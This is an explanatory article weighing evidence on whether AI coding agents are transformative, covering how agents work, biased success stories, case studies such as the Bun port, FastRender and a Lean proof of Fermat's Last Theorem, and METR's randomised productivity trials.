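# Are AI coding agents transformative or mostly hype? How the conflicting claims are assessed, and why opinion divides

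## What exactly do people disagree about?

AI coding agents are computer programs that write, run, test and revise other programs with little human supervision. Each is built on a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text and code and responds to text with more text. Agents became an established kind of programming tool in the first half of 2025, according to *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), and programmers have argued about them ever since. Some say that agents have already transformed software work, while others say that the effect is small, or that it vanishes after accounting for the time people spend checking and repairing the results.

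People disagree partly because "transformative" can mean at least six different things, and someone who calls agents hype may be denying any of them. Two programmers may accept the same facts and still disagree because one is thinking of what an agent did one afternoon and the other of what their company sold last year. It helps to look first at what an agent does.

### One bug, from request to release

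In an invented but ordinary case, a company sells a program that prints invoices, and a customer complains that discounted invoices show the wrong tax. A developer records the fault as an issue, an entry in the project's shared list of problems and tasks. The developer then opens a coding agent and, in a sentence or two, asks it to find out why the tax on discounted invoices is wrong and fix it.

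*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the developer's request, standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, the permissions in force and a few facts about the computer, such as which folder the work is in. The model then either writes a final message to the developer or calls a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. If it calls a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model answers with only a message. One request from the developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

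The rounds for the invoice bug might resemble an example in *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's manual for a competing agent. The agent runs the project's tests (small programs that check whether the software gives the expected answers), reads the error, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. Suppose it finds that the program calculates the tax before subtracting the discount, so it swaps the two steps. A different test then fails because the refund page relied on the old order, and the agent fixes that too. A chatbot could have suggested the first fix to anyone who pasted in the right lines, but it would have had no way to discover the second problem.

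*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Both vary, so people who say "I tried a coding agent" may have used quite different things. The harness gives the model its tools, files, memory and permission to act. In Anthropic's agent, the developer can insist on approving every edit and command or can let most of them through. The harness also saves copies of files so that the developer can reverse an edit, but it cannot reverse an action on an outside system such as a live database. The model may be a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at that date and usually one of the most expensive to use, or it may be a cheaper model that is free, older, smaller or open-weight, meaning that anybody can download and run it.

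The agent stops when the model generates a closing message, which reflects only the model's own assessment of the work. If no test covers discounted invoices in a foreign currency, every test can pass while part of the bug remains.

The customer still has the old program at this point. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economics paper on these tools, sets out the remaining steps. The developer or the agent records the edits as a commit, a labelled bundle of changes that the team can later reverse. The commit sits on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code alone. Somebody then submits a pull request, which proposes the changes for review before they join the main code. A colleague reads it, perhaps asks for the missing currency test, and eventually merges it. The customer gets the repair only with the next release, a numbered version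 of the program that the company makes available to its users. Somebody has to decide when to release it, what else to include, and whether to tell customers that their old invoices were wrong.

### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools into three generations, according to how much of that sequence each one takes over.

Autocomplete came first. GitHub Copilot, which went on sale in June 2022, suggests the next lines of code as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. It would not help much with the invoice bug until the developer had found the right file. ChatGPT arrived that November, and programmers soon began pasting error messages into it and copying code out. The economists leave chatbots out of their three generations, partly because people also use them for many things other than code.

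*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists several early attempts at agents from 2023, including AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which could already write files and try again after a failure. They couldn't keep this up, mostly because the models inside them were too weak. The idea of running a model in a loop is therefore older than the products people now argue about.

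The second generation, interactive agents, dates from early 2025 and includes Cursor, a code editor, and Claude Code, which started out in the text window where programmers type commands. The developer describes a task, stays nearby to interrupt, correct and approve the agent's work, and remains responsible for adding the result to the code base. The economists call these "sync" agents because the developer and the agent work at the same time.

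Autonomous agents, or "async" agents, followed within months. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns an issue to it, as they would to a colleague, and then does something else. The agent starts a computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits and tests it, and opens a draft pull request for the developer to review.

The line between the last two generations has blurred because Codex and Claude Code can work either way. The difference now depends more on how closely the developer watches than on which product they use. In the economists' scheme, autocomplete helps with lines of code, interactive agents write whole files and assist with commits and pull requests, and autonomous agents produce the pull request themselves. In all three, people still start projects and put out releases, and that boundary has held up better than the one between generations.

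A tool's generation is also a poor guide to its strength. *November Inflection* (2026) dates a turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, a model that ran in the existing Claude Code harness. Someone who gave up on Claude Code in the summer of 2025 and someone who first tried it that Christmas used the same generation of tool but may have had very different experiences.

### Six claims that share one word

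Here are the claims that "transformative" tends to run together, in rough order from the smallest to the largest.

1. Capability: an agent can do a hard task at all. One success is enough to establish this.
2. Reliability: it does such tasks correctly nearly every time, or at least fails in ways that people notice before any harm follows.
3. Speed: developers finish tasks faster with AI, after counting the time they spend writing requests, waiting, checking and repairing. The speed gain is how many times faster a given task gets done.
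4. Value: developers' work is worth more. The value gain is how many times more valuable a person's whole output is with AI than without it.
5. Shipped software: firms put more software, or better software, into the hands of users.
6. Jobs and the economy: employment, wages or national output change noticeably.

Speed and value are the easiest to confuse. Suppose an agent takes one hour to write a chart-drawing tool that would have taken a developer ten. The speed gain is tenfold, but if the tool saves the developer ten minutes a month, and nobody would have spent ten hours building it, the value gain is almost nothing. An agent may also add value where the speed gain can't be calculated. If a developer uses one to finish a valuable project that was previously out of reach, there is no realistic "time without AI" to compare against.

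Coding agents can also speed up work without producing reliable code. Cal Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a senior engineer who wrote in January 2026 that a week's task now took two days. Months later, the engineer wrote again to say that features built with the agent had crashed the company's product twice, and that the boss had threatened dismissal if it happened again. The first letter may have been accurate about how long the tasks took, but the engineer wrote it before anyone knew how the code would perform.

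A later claim among the six can be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, an employer could cut jobs because it expects gains from AI that never come, which would make the claim about jobs true and the claim about shipped software false.

### A tenfold gain that ships nothing extra

People disagree most about the gap between what coding agents can do and how much software gets shipped. An example that the programmer James Bennett borrows from the chief executive of Tailscale, a networking company, in *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026) shows how this gap can arise. An agent writes code in 3 minutes that would have taken a person 30, but a colleague still needs 5 hours to review it, so the total time falls only from 5 hours 30 minutes to 5 hours 3 minutes.

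Writing the code has become ten times faster, but the whole job has only gone from 330 minutes to 303, a saving of about 8%. If the developer sensibly spends those 27 minutes checking the agent's work before passing it on, the job takes as long as it did before.

It can be worse for the team. Suppose the five hours are all working time and one person does all the reviewing in a 40-hour week, so eight changes get through each week. With agents, the developers can propose eighty, but the reviewer still gets through only eight, and the other seventy-two pile up. A visitor astonished by watching the agent work and a customer who sees no difference between this year's releases and last year's would both be giving accurate reports.

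That illustrates what can happen, but not how far it does. A team could review small changes more lightly, or use agents to help with reviewing. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, an essay by a programmer with nearly 15 years' experience, tries to explain why agents seem so impressive in personal use yet do so little for most larger organisations. It attributes much of this to unwritten knowledge that agents lack and to the work of coordinating many people. But it accepts that young companies might avoid many of these problems by organising themselves around agents from the start. It also raises the possibility that some employees keep their output the same and use the time saved to work less hard.

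### Three careful positions

Slogans are hard to match to any one of the six claims. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, wrote on the blog antirez in January 2026 that "AI is going to change programming forever", which could mean any of them. More careful writers are easier to place, and they disagree less than the labels "transformative" and "hype" suggest.

On the transformative side, the developer Avdi Grimm, in *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, calls agents "a personal force-multiplier for building and refactoring robust code at scale". (Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does.) This is a claim about capability, speed and value for one experienced person. The claim about reliability is conditional, since Grimm describes constant review, strict tests and automatic checks that block bad code. Grimm claims much less about firms, and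 accepts reports that many organisations get no return on their spending. Grimm also discloses that they are building a course on working with coding agents.

Bennett, the sceptic, expects any gains to be "incremental and evolutionary". The argument comes from *No Silver Bullet*, a 1980s essay by the computer scientist Fred Brooks. Brooks divided the difficulty of software into an accidental part, which comes from clumsy tools, and an essential part, which comes from working out precisely what the program should do. If a tool removes a fraction *p* of all the work and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, so a tenfold gain requires removing nine tenths of the work. Brooks elsewhere estimated that coding takes about a sixth of a project's schedule, and eliminating it would make the whole project only 1.2 times as fast.

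So Bennett can fully accept the claims about what agents can do and still doubt any large gain in speed, value or shipped software. The argument's main weakness is its assumption that agents only write code. In the invoice example, the agent also found the cause and ran the tests, and Brooks's schedule gave about half the time to testing. If agents took over all of that work too, *p* would be two thirds and the limit would rise to threefold, which is still well short of tenfold but more than "incremental" suggests.

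The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stand somewhere in the middle. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they describe software work as a sandwich with three layers: people deciding what to build, the building itself, and people checking the result and answering for it. AI has compressed the middle layer, they write, but "has left the two ends largely unchanged". They accept that agents are capable and speed up building, but think they are too unreliable for teams to ship important code without checking it. They reject the forecast of mass layoffs and suspect that cheaper software may increase the demand for engineers.

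None of the three denies that agents can do difficult work, and none says that firms as a whole are shipping vastly more software. Grimm and Bennett mainly disagree about how much an individual developer gains when all parts of the job are counted. Grimm sees an enormous gain, while Bennett, who mostly builds database-backed websites, sees little.

### Comparing with a world without AI

A single finished program can settle a claim about capability. Every claim from speed onwards compares what happened with AI to what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers estimate it in two main ways.

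A randomised trial uses chance to decide which people or tasks get AI. With enough tasks, hard and easy ones fall roughly evenly into the groups with and without AI, so a difference in average time suggests that AI is the cause.

Firms seldom assign tools at random, so researchers also use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in a group that did not. If adopters go from 10 merged pull requests a month to 14, while the others go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 2 extra pull requests a month. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use a version of the method for companies that adopted AI tools at different dates.

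Either method can be distorted by a selection effect, which occurs when the people or tasks studied differ systematically from those left out. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to follow up its early-2025 trial of AI tools. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helps those developers most, a trial without them would make the tools look less useful than they are.

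## What can a single success or failure story prove?

One true success story is enough to show that an agent can do a task, even if many other people fail. But it is very weak evidence of how often agents succeed at it, because people write up only the attempts they find worth telling.

### Two hundred success stories

Suppose 10,000 people each ask an agent to build a small game over a weekend, and 2% of them succeed spectacularly. If those 200 people all post their results and the other 9,800 don't, anyone following the subject will read 200 impressive and honest stories. A newcomer who tries the same thing has a 1 in 50 chance of the same result.

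The number of stories is the product of three quantities:

stories = attempts × success rate × share of successes that people post

The 200 stories could equally have come from 400 people with a 50% success rate, or from 10,000 people with a 20% success rate of whom only one in ten posted. Readers who see only the stories can't tell which. The number of stories also grows as agents become more popular, even if the agents don't improve. At a 2% success rate, 100,000 people would produce 2,000 stories.

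A single story is even weaker evidence. If agents succeeded at a task only once in a thousand tries, 10,000 attempts would still be almost certain to produce at least one success. The chance of none would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Hearing of one success therefore barely helps anyone tell whether agents succeed once in a thousand tries or nine times in ten.

Failure stories have the same problem. Suppose a much better agent succeeds 98% of the time. Then 200 of the 10,000 people lose a weekend's work and have reason to complain, while few of the other 9,800 bother to report that the tool did its job. Readers could see 200 failure stories about a tool that nearly always works.

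Failures also prove less than successes do. One success refutes the claim that agents can't do a task, but one failure refutes only the claim that they always can, which few people make. A failure is also evidence only about the model, harness and instructions used. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini asked successive Anthropic models to write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working one. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large collections of tests but couldn't compile any big real program. In early 2026 a team of 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile the core of the Linux operating system, so an accurate report of Opus 4.5's failure would have been out of date within months.

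### What people offer as proof

In January 2026, in *Ask HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, the programmer terabytest asked for evidence that coding with agents works. Terabytest reasonably required that the agent create more value than technical debt (the future work of repairing hasty code) and that its code be sound enough for the person responsible for the design to approve it. Terabytest had just spent a weekend using Codex to build an iPhone app that reminds people to feed their pets. The first version was surprisingly good, but fixing bugs kept introducing new ones, and terabytest gave up.

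The early replies were confident but contained little that an outsider could check. One person wrote that "It's obvious there's something to this even if we can't quantify it yet". Another said that a father-in-law's school in Mexico now makes its teaching materials with ChatGPT, which may well be true but doesn't involve a coding agent. A sceptic was willing to bet that timing two tasks would show no significant gain from AI, but gave no timings.

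Some replies suggested why counting stories won't work. One commenter had turned down $200 to post about a new version of an agent product. Another claimed that their company had done one or two years of planned work in months, and never mentioned AI publicly for fear of attracting competitors. Companies can pay for success stories that nobody would otherwise have told, or keep their own successes secret. Loyalty to one side can also affect what people share.

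The thread's best example of a misleading story is a post by a principal engineer at Google, who said Claude Code did in an hour what a team couldn't do in a year. According to a commenter, the engineer added two days later that the team had built several versions during that year, that the agent had been given what they had learned, and that it had produced a "toy" version. The one-hour figure may be accurate, but it doesn't include the team's year of work.

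### Questions to ask of a story

A careful reader can get more out of a story by asking:

1. Is the product public? If so, strangers can run it and look for faults.
2. Which model and harness did the person use, and when?
3. What did it cost? Carlini's compiler used just under $20,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices, which says little about what somebody can do with a $20 subscription.
4. How many attempts did it take? An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries.
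5. How much did people steer it?
6. Did a test suite or an earlier version already exist? Tests tell the agent when it has made a mistake, and an earlier version settles most of the design.
7. What would have happened without AI?
8. Does the result still work months later?

Grimm's enthusiastic account in *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?* answers the question about steering very well, but it names no project and gives no times or costs. Even if it is entirely accurate, a reader couldn't use it to work out what another programmer should expect.

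It is easy to forget to ask what would have happened without AI. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The job covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that it would have taken a small team a year by hand. This doesn't mean that AI saved a year of the team's work, because Sumner also says that the company couldn't have accepted a year without improvements for users, and would have imposed stricter rules on the existing code instead. The Rust version should therefore be compared with a tidier Zig version, and nobody knows how good that would have been. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and supplied a pre-release model for the work.

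Bun also shows how quickly a story can change. According to heise's *AI Porting*, Sumner wrote on 5 May that there was "a very high chance" of throwing all the new code out. The team merged it nine days later.

### Two card games for $26

In notes published by METR (2026), a researcher looked for tasks that agents would probably fail, and chose to have Opus 4.6 rebuild simplified, text-only versions of two card-based video games, Slay the Spire and Balatro. The model ran in a very simple loop with internet access. The two runs cost about $20 and $6, and both produced games that were mostly playable but had plenty of faults. In one, the map was so clumsy that it was hard to see which places connected. The researcher guessed that reaching the same quality by hand would take them 2 to 8 weeks, though some colleagues thought it could go faster.

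Most success stories are chosen because they succeeded. Here the researcher chose the tasks first, expected failure, and reported all five runs, including the bad ones. The interface in the first Balatro attempt was so awkward that the researcher wrote clearer instructions and started again. Later, the agent had one try at each full game. One result had obvious flaws and the other was unplayable. The $26 therefore covers only the two good runs, and it leaves out the researcher's own time.

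The task was also easier because both games already exist and fans have documented their rules in detail online. The agent didn't need to invent anything or work out whether the game was fun. The result is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could do weeks' worth of this kind of engineering for the price of a meal, but poor evidence about whether it could design a new game.

In July the researcher went back to the Slay the Spire version and found moderate problems that two hours of play in March had not exposed. They wrote that this fitted a wider impression that agents' work often looks good at first but worse on closer examination, whereas a first look at human work is more informative. If so, most success stories are too rosy, because people tend to write them soon after the agent finishes.

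### A port that came with 9,200 tests

Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, gives nearly everything on the checklist. JustHTML is an HTML parser, a program that reads the code of a web page and works out its structure, even if the page is badly written. Willison asked Codex to translate it from Python into another programming language, JavaScript. The agent wrote 9,000 lines that passed 9,200 tests, which took eight short prompts and about four hours. Willison spent part of that time buying a Christmas tree and watching a film. The computing would have cost $29.41 at list prices, but a $20 monthly subscription covered it.

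Willison spent his four hours building on existing work. The tests already existed, and so did the Python version, which its creator, Emil Stenström, had spent a couple of months on, also with agents. At one point he had them rewrite it after a close study of an older parser in Rust.

Willison concludes that an agent will very probably solve, sooner or later, any problem that people can reduce to a robust test suite. This port supports that, and so does Bun, whose existing tests could check the new version because they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. But HTML is an unusually favourable case, since its official specification defines what to do even with broken pages. Few companies have such a complete specification for their invoicing. Without one, somebody first has to decide the right answer in thousands of odd situations, and the port doesn't show how well an agent would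 do that.

It isn't meaningful to calculate how much time the agent saved on the port, because Willison did it out of curiosity and might never have written the library by hand. He also left open how much better an expert team's version would be, and whether it was responsible to publish software made this way.

### A browser that failed on Friday and ran on Monday

In mid-January 2026 Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, announced in a post that a swarm of agents had run for a week without human intervention and built a web browser, FastRender, that "kind of works". The post got over 6 million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Cursor had put the browser's code online, so other people could try it.

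On 16 January, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the browser wouldn't compile, meaning that its code couldn't be turned into a program. The attempt stopped with 34 errors, and embedding-shapes searched back through 100 commits without finding one that compiled cleanly. They proposed that a browser should, at a minimum, compile and display a trivial page before anyone claims to have built one.

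By Monday, Cursor had added instructions for building the browser. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports that he followed them and got a working browser. It displayed Google's home page legibly, but with a huge stray plus sign near the search button. The project would have looked like a sham to someone who read only Friday's story, but not to someone who read only Monday's.

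Wilson Lin, the engineer behind FastRender, later explained the broken commits to Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. About 2,000 agents were running at the peak, and making every commit compile would have forced them to wait for each other, so Lin let them introduce small errors that other agents soon fixed. Lin wanted to study how large groups of agents behave and never meant the browser for serious use. This makes the broken commits less damning, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Cursor had announced a browser without pointing to a working version.

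People also disputed the claim that the agents had written the browser's engine "from scratch". The Hacker News commenter nindalf found human-written libraries in it, including one for reading HTML and one for running JavaScript, and concluded that it was little more than Servo, an existing browser project. Willison thought the display glitches were too obvious for the engine to be mostly Servo. Lin confirmed that the agents had brought in outside code, partly because they had no instructions on how much to write themselves. "From scratch" was an exaggeration, but the agents still did a lot of the work.

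Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, describes how the critic, embedding-shapes, then directed a single Codex agent for three days and ended up with 20,000 lines of code that display web pages, using no outside Rust libraries. The two browsers may differ a lot in what they can do, so the comparison isn't fair. But the smaller project is arguably better evidence for coding agents than the announcement that prompted it, and it raises doubts about how much the other agents and the million-plus lines of code were adding.

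### Fermat's Last Theorem

People can argue indefinitely about whether most software works, but a computer can check whether a mathematical proof is correct. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete version that a computer can check. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days, in a language called Lean, whose checker verifies every step.

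Lean's acceptance of a proof still needs some scrutiny. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a joke proof that fits on one screen and that Lean appeared to accept. It exploited a bug that made two ways of running the same text operation give different answers, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The trick can be detected, though, because Lean can list the axioms (starting assumptions) behind a proof, and the joke relies on an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler.

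Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that it proves the right statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a rival effort to formalise the theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled the code independently, looked for signs of cheating and found none. This is about as strong as evidence from a single case can be that agents can do something extraordinarily difficult.

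The proof is much less useful as a guide to anyone's everyday work. Anthropic used an unreleased model. The Next Web estimated a cost of $300,000 by pricing the model's six billion output tokens, the chunks of text it generated, at the rate for a comparable public model. That figure is only illustrative because Anthropic doesn't pay itself list prices. Early attempts failed as the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of what remains to be proved. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, credits it with making the proof possible. The Next Web goes further and calls the platform the only variable that changed, but Anthropic ran no controlled comparison, and the finished proof reused some work from the failed attempts.

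People steered the agents very little. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they commented on priorities and offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. But the agents had a published exposition of the proof to follow, a large library of formalised mathematics to build on, and 106 files that they adapted from earlier projects.

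The 11 days and Buzzard's five-year, £1 million grant aren't directly comparable, because Buzzard is formalising a more modern proof and has promised to contribute material to Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics. Anthropic's code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, so a large part of Buzzard's job remains.

The agents also had an exact, one-line statement of their goal, and they could use a machine to check whether each step was valid. Developers rarely have these advantages. The developer with the invoice bug has only a customer's complaint and an incomplete set of tests.

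## Do experienced developers finish tasks faster in controlled trials?

In the best-known randomised trial, from early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. A follow-up that began in August 2025 suggests that AI had started to save them time, but it can't show how much, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### Trials of autocomplete

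The first trials tested autocomplete tools. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot took 56% less time than those without, which means they worked about 2.3 times as fast.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Developers with AI completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most, according to the summary in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that senior developers who already knew their code base showed little or no measurable gain.

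Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness in each kind of trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The task of writing a basic HTTP server is unlike most software work, and the models had probably seen many similar programs in training. The company experiments used real work but counted pull requests, so a developer could double the count by splitting one change into two pull requests.

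### A coin toss for each task

Becker and colleagues at METR designed their trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On average the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code and strict standards for accepting changes.

Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, broken up where possible into pieces of two hours or less. After they forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it. Because the developers had already defined the tasks, they couldn't improve their results by splitting the work differently.

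One task was to fix a sentence-splitting program that treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. A coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models in February and March 2025, when most of the work took place. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed, alongside chat and autocomplete. METR paid them $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported their own times, including any time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

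Before the trial, METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

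On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but the measured effect was an increase to 119 minutes.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with or without AI. They could also tell where AI would do the least harm, since it didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected the biggest savings. But they were wrong about whether it helped overall, even after weeks of using it. An experienced developer's sincere report of working 20% faster is therefore weak evidence that they are working faster at all.

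### How 246 times become one percentage

Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the results:

log(*T*) = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log(*F*) + error

*T* is the time a task took, *F* is how long the developer predicted it would take without AI, and AI is 1 if the task was randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 if it wasn't. The logarithms turn percentage changes into additions, so a 19% increase corresponds to the same *β* for a 20-minute task as for a two-hour one. The best fit for *β* was about 0.17, and e to the power of 0.17 is about 1.19, so tasks took about 19% more time when AI was allowed. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39% more time.

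The equation includes the forecast *F* because the coin flips happened to put slightly longer tasks in the AI-allowed group. Developers had expected those tasks to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Comparing average times without adjusting for this difference gives a slowdown of 34%.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data and reproduced the 19% figure exactly. That figure describes a typical task. A manager might care more about total hours, which rose by 24% on Lijo's calculation. The increase in total hours is larger because times varied more with AI, and a few very long tasks count for more in a total.

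Sixteen people is also a small sample. Using a method meant for small groups, Lijo gets an interval from 0.2% less time to 42% more, which barely includes zero. Lijo estimates that a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks and more developers. Small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so the 19% figure is rough. The evidence against a large speed-up is much stronger, because both intervals stop far short of the 24% reduction in time the developers expected.

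The average doesn't show how many tasks AI helped with either. Suppose four tasks take 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours by hand, while four similar tasks take 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 hours with AI. AI may add half an hour to every task, or it may take half an hour off each of the three longer tasks but make the one-hour task take 4.5 hours. Both would produce these times, and since nobody did the same task twice, the data can't show which happened. Lijo calculates that METR's results are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

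### What slowed the developers down?

METR's staff watched and labelled 143 hours of the screen recordings. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They were also idle a little more often, and one developer said they went on Twitter while the AI worked.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is the developers' over-optimism. Using AI was optional, so developers could have stopped if they had noticed it was slowing them down, but they mostly didn't notice.

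Two other factors concern what the developers knew. The AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done often, where they needed less help. They also knew things nobody had written down, such as why one odd-looking line had to stay to keep the program working with older software. One developer compared the AI to somebody new to the project.

The projects' size and the tools' unreliability also seem to have mattered. Developers reported that AI made stray edits in big files, which they then had to find and remove. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and over half said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem before throwing its work away and starting again by hand.

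The study gives stronger evidence against some mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the result. Developers used AI when it was forbidden in only 3 of the 54 tasks with labelled recordings. Those who finished everything they had promised to do were slowed by 21%, and measuring time from the recordings instead of the developers' own reports made almost no difference.

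The evidence on the other ten explanations was mixed or missing. Even the five supported explanations are tentative, because 246 tasks are too few to test all 21 separately.

### Did they need more practice?

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial, so perhaps they were still learning. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* stresses how much effort these tools take to learn, and cites Quentin Anthony, a PhD student with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, who achieved a 38% speed-up. The newsletter also gathered views from about 200 engineers, and those who had used AI tools for six months or less were more likely to be negative about them. That doesn't prove that practice helps, because engineers often said they had tried the tools, been disappointed and stopped, so the long-term users are partly the people for whom AI worked from the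 start.

Becker and colleagues found no sign that developers improved over their first eight tasks with AI, or over their first 50 hours with Cursor. After publication, a second developer corrected an error in the data, saying they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including them moves the estimate for people with over 50 hours' experience from about a 25% speed-up to roughly zero. The evidence on whether practice helps therefore comes from two people with opposite results. Much longer experience could still help, but this trial can't show it.

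Another objection is that the trial tested AI where it was least likely to help, among experts working on old, complicated code they knew well. The paper largely agrees, and says its results are consistent with substantial speed-ups on small new projects or in code the developer doesn't know. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) later reported a similar pattern at one company, where gains were smallest in older code. METR (2025) also worried that people would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools are useless in general. But expert maintenance of large code bases is a big part of professional software work, and the part where confident claims of a speed-up most needed testing.

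*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) objects that the agent was weak and that developers worked alongside it instead of letting it work alone. This limits how far the trial's results apply to later agents. METR's own early tests found that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often produce the core of a solution unaided in these projects, but they left out documentation or important tests, or broke style rules, so someone would still have had to finish the work.

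Measuring completion time may also have missed some benefits. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. Someone might reasonably accept slower work if it is easier. But easier work would not support the developers' claim that AI made them faster.

### The developers who wouldn't go back

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with better models and a wider range of developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust the results. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 were new. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

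| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The intervals for both later estimates include zero, and the returning developers are only those from the original group who were willing to take part again. The first two rows therefore can't reliably show that AI went from adding 19% to task time to cutting it by 18% in less than a year. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) points out that some people presented the 18% as METR's new finding.

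The trouble began when a growing share of developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even though METR would pay them for tasks of their own choosing. This produced the selection effect described earlier. One developer whom METR had invited back from the first trial felt torn, wanting to help update the evidence but enjoying AI too much to give it up.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers had less reason to accept working without AI. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, but the pay cut makes it hard to be sure. The number of refusals is therefore not a reliable measure of how much AI had improved.

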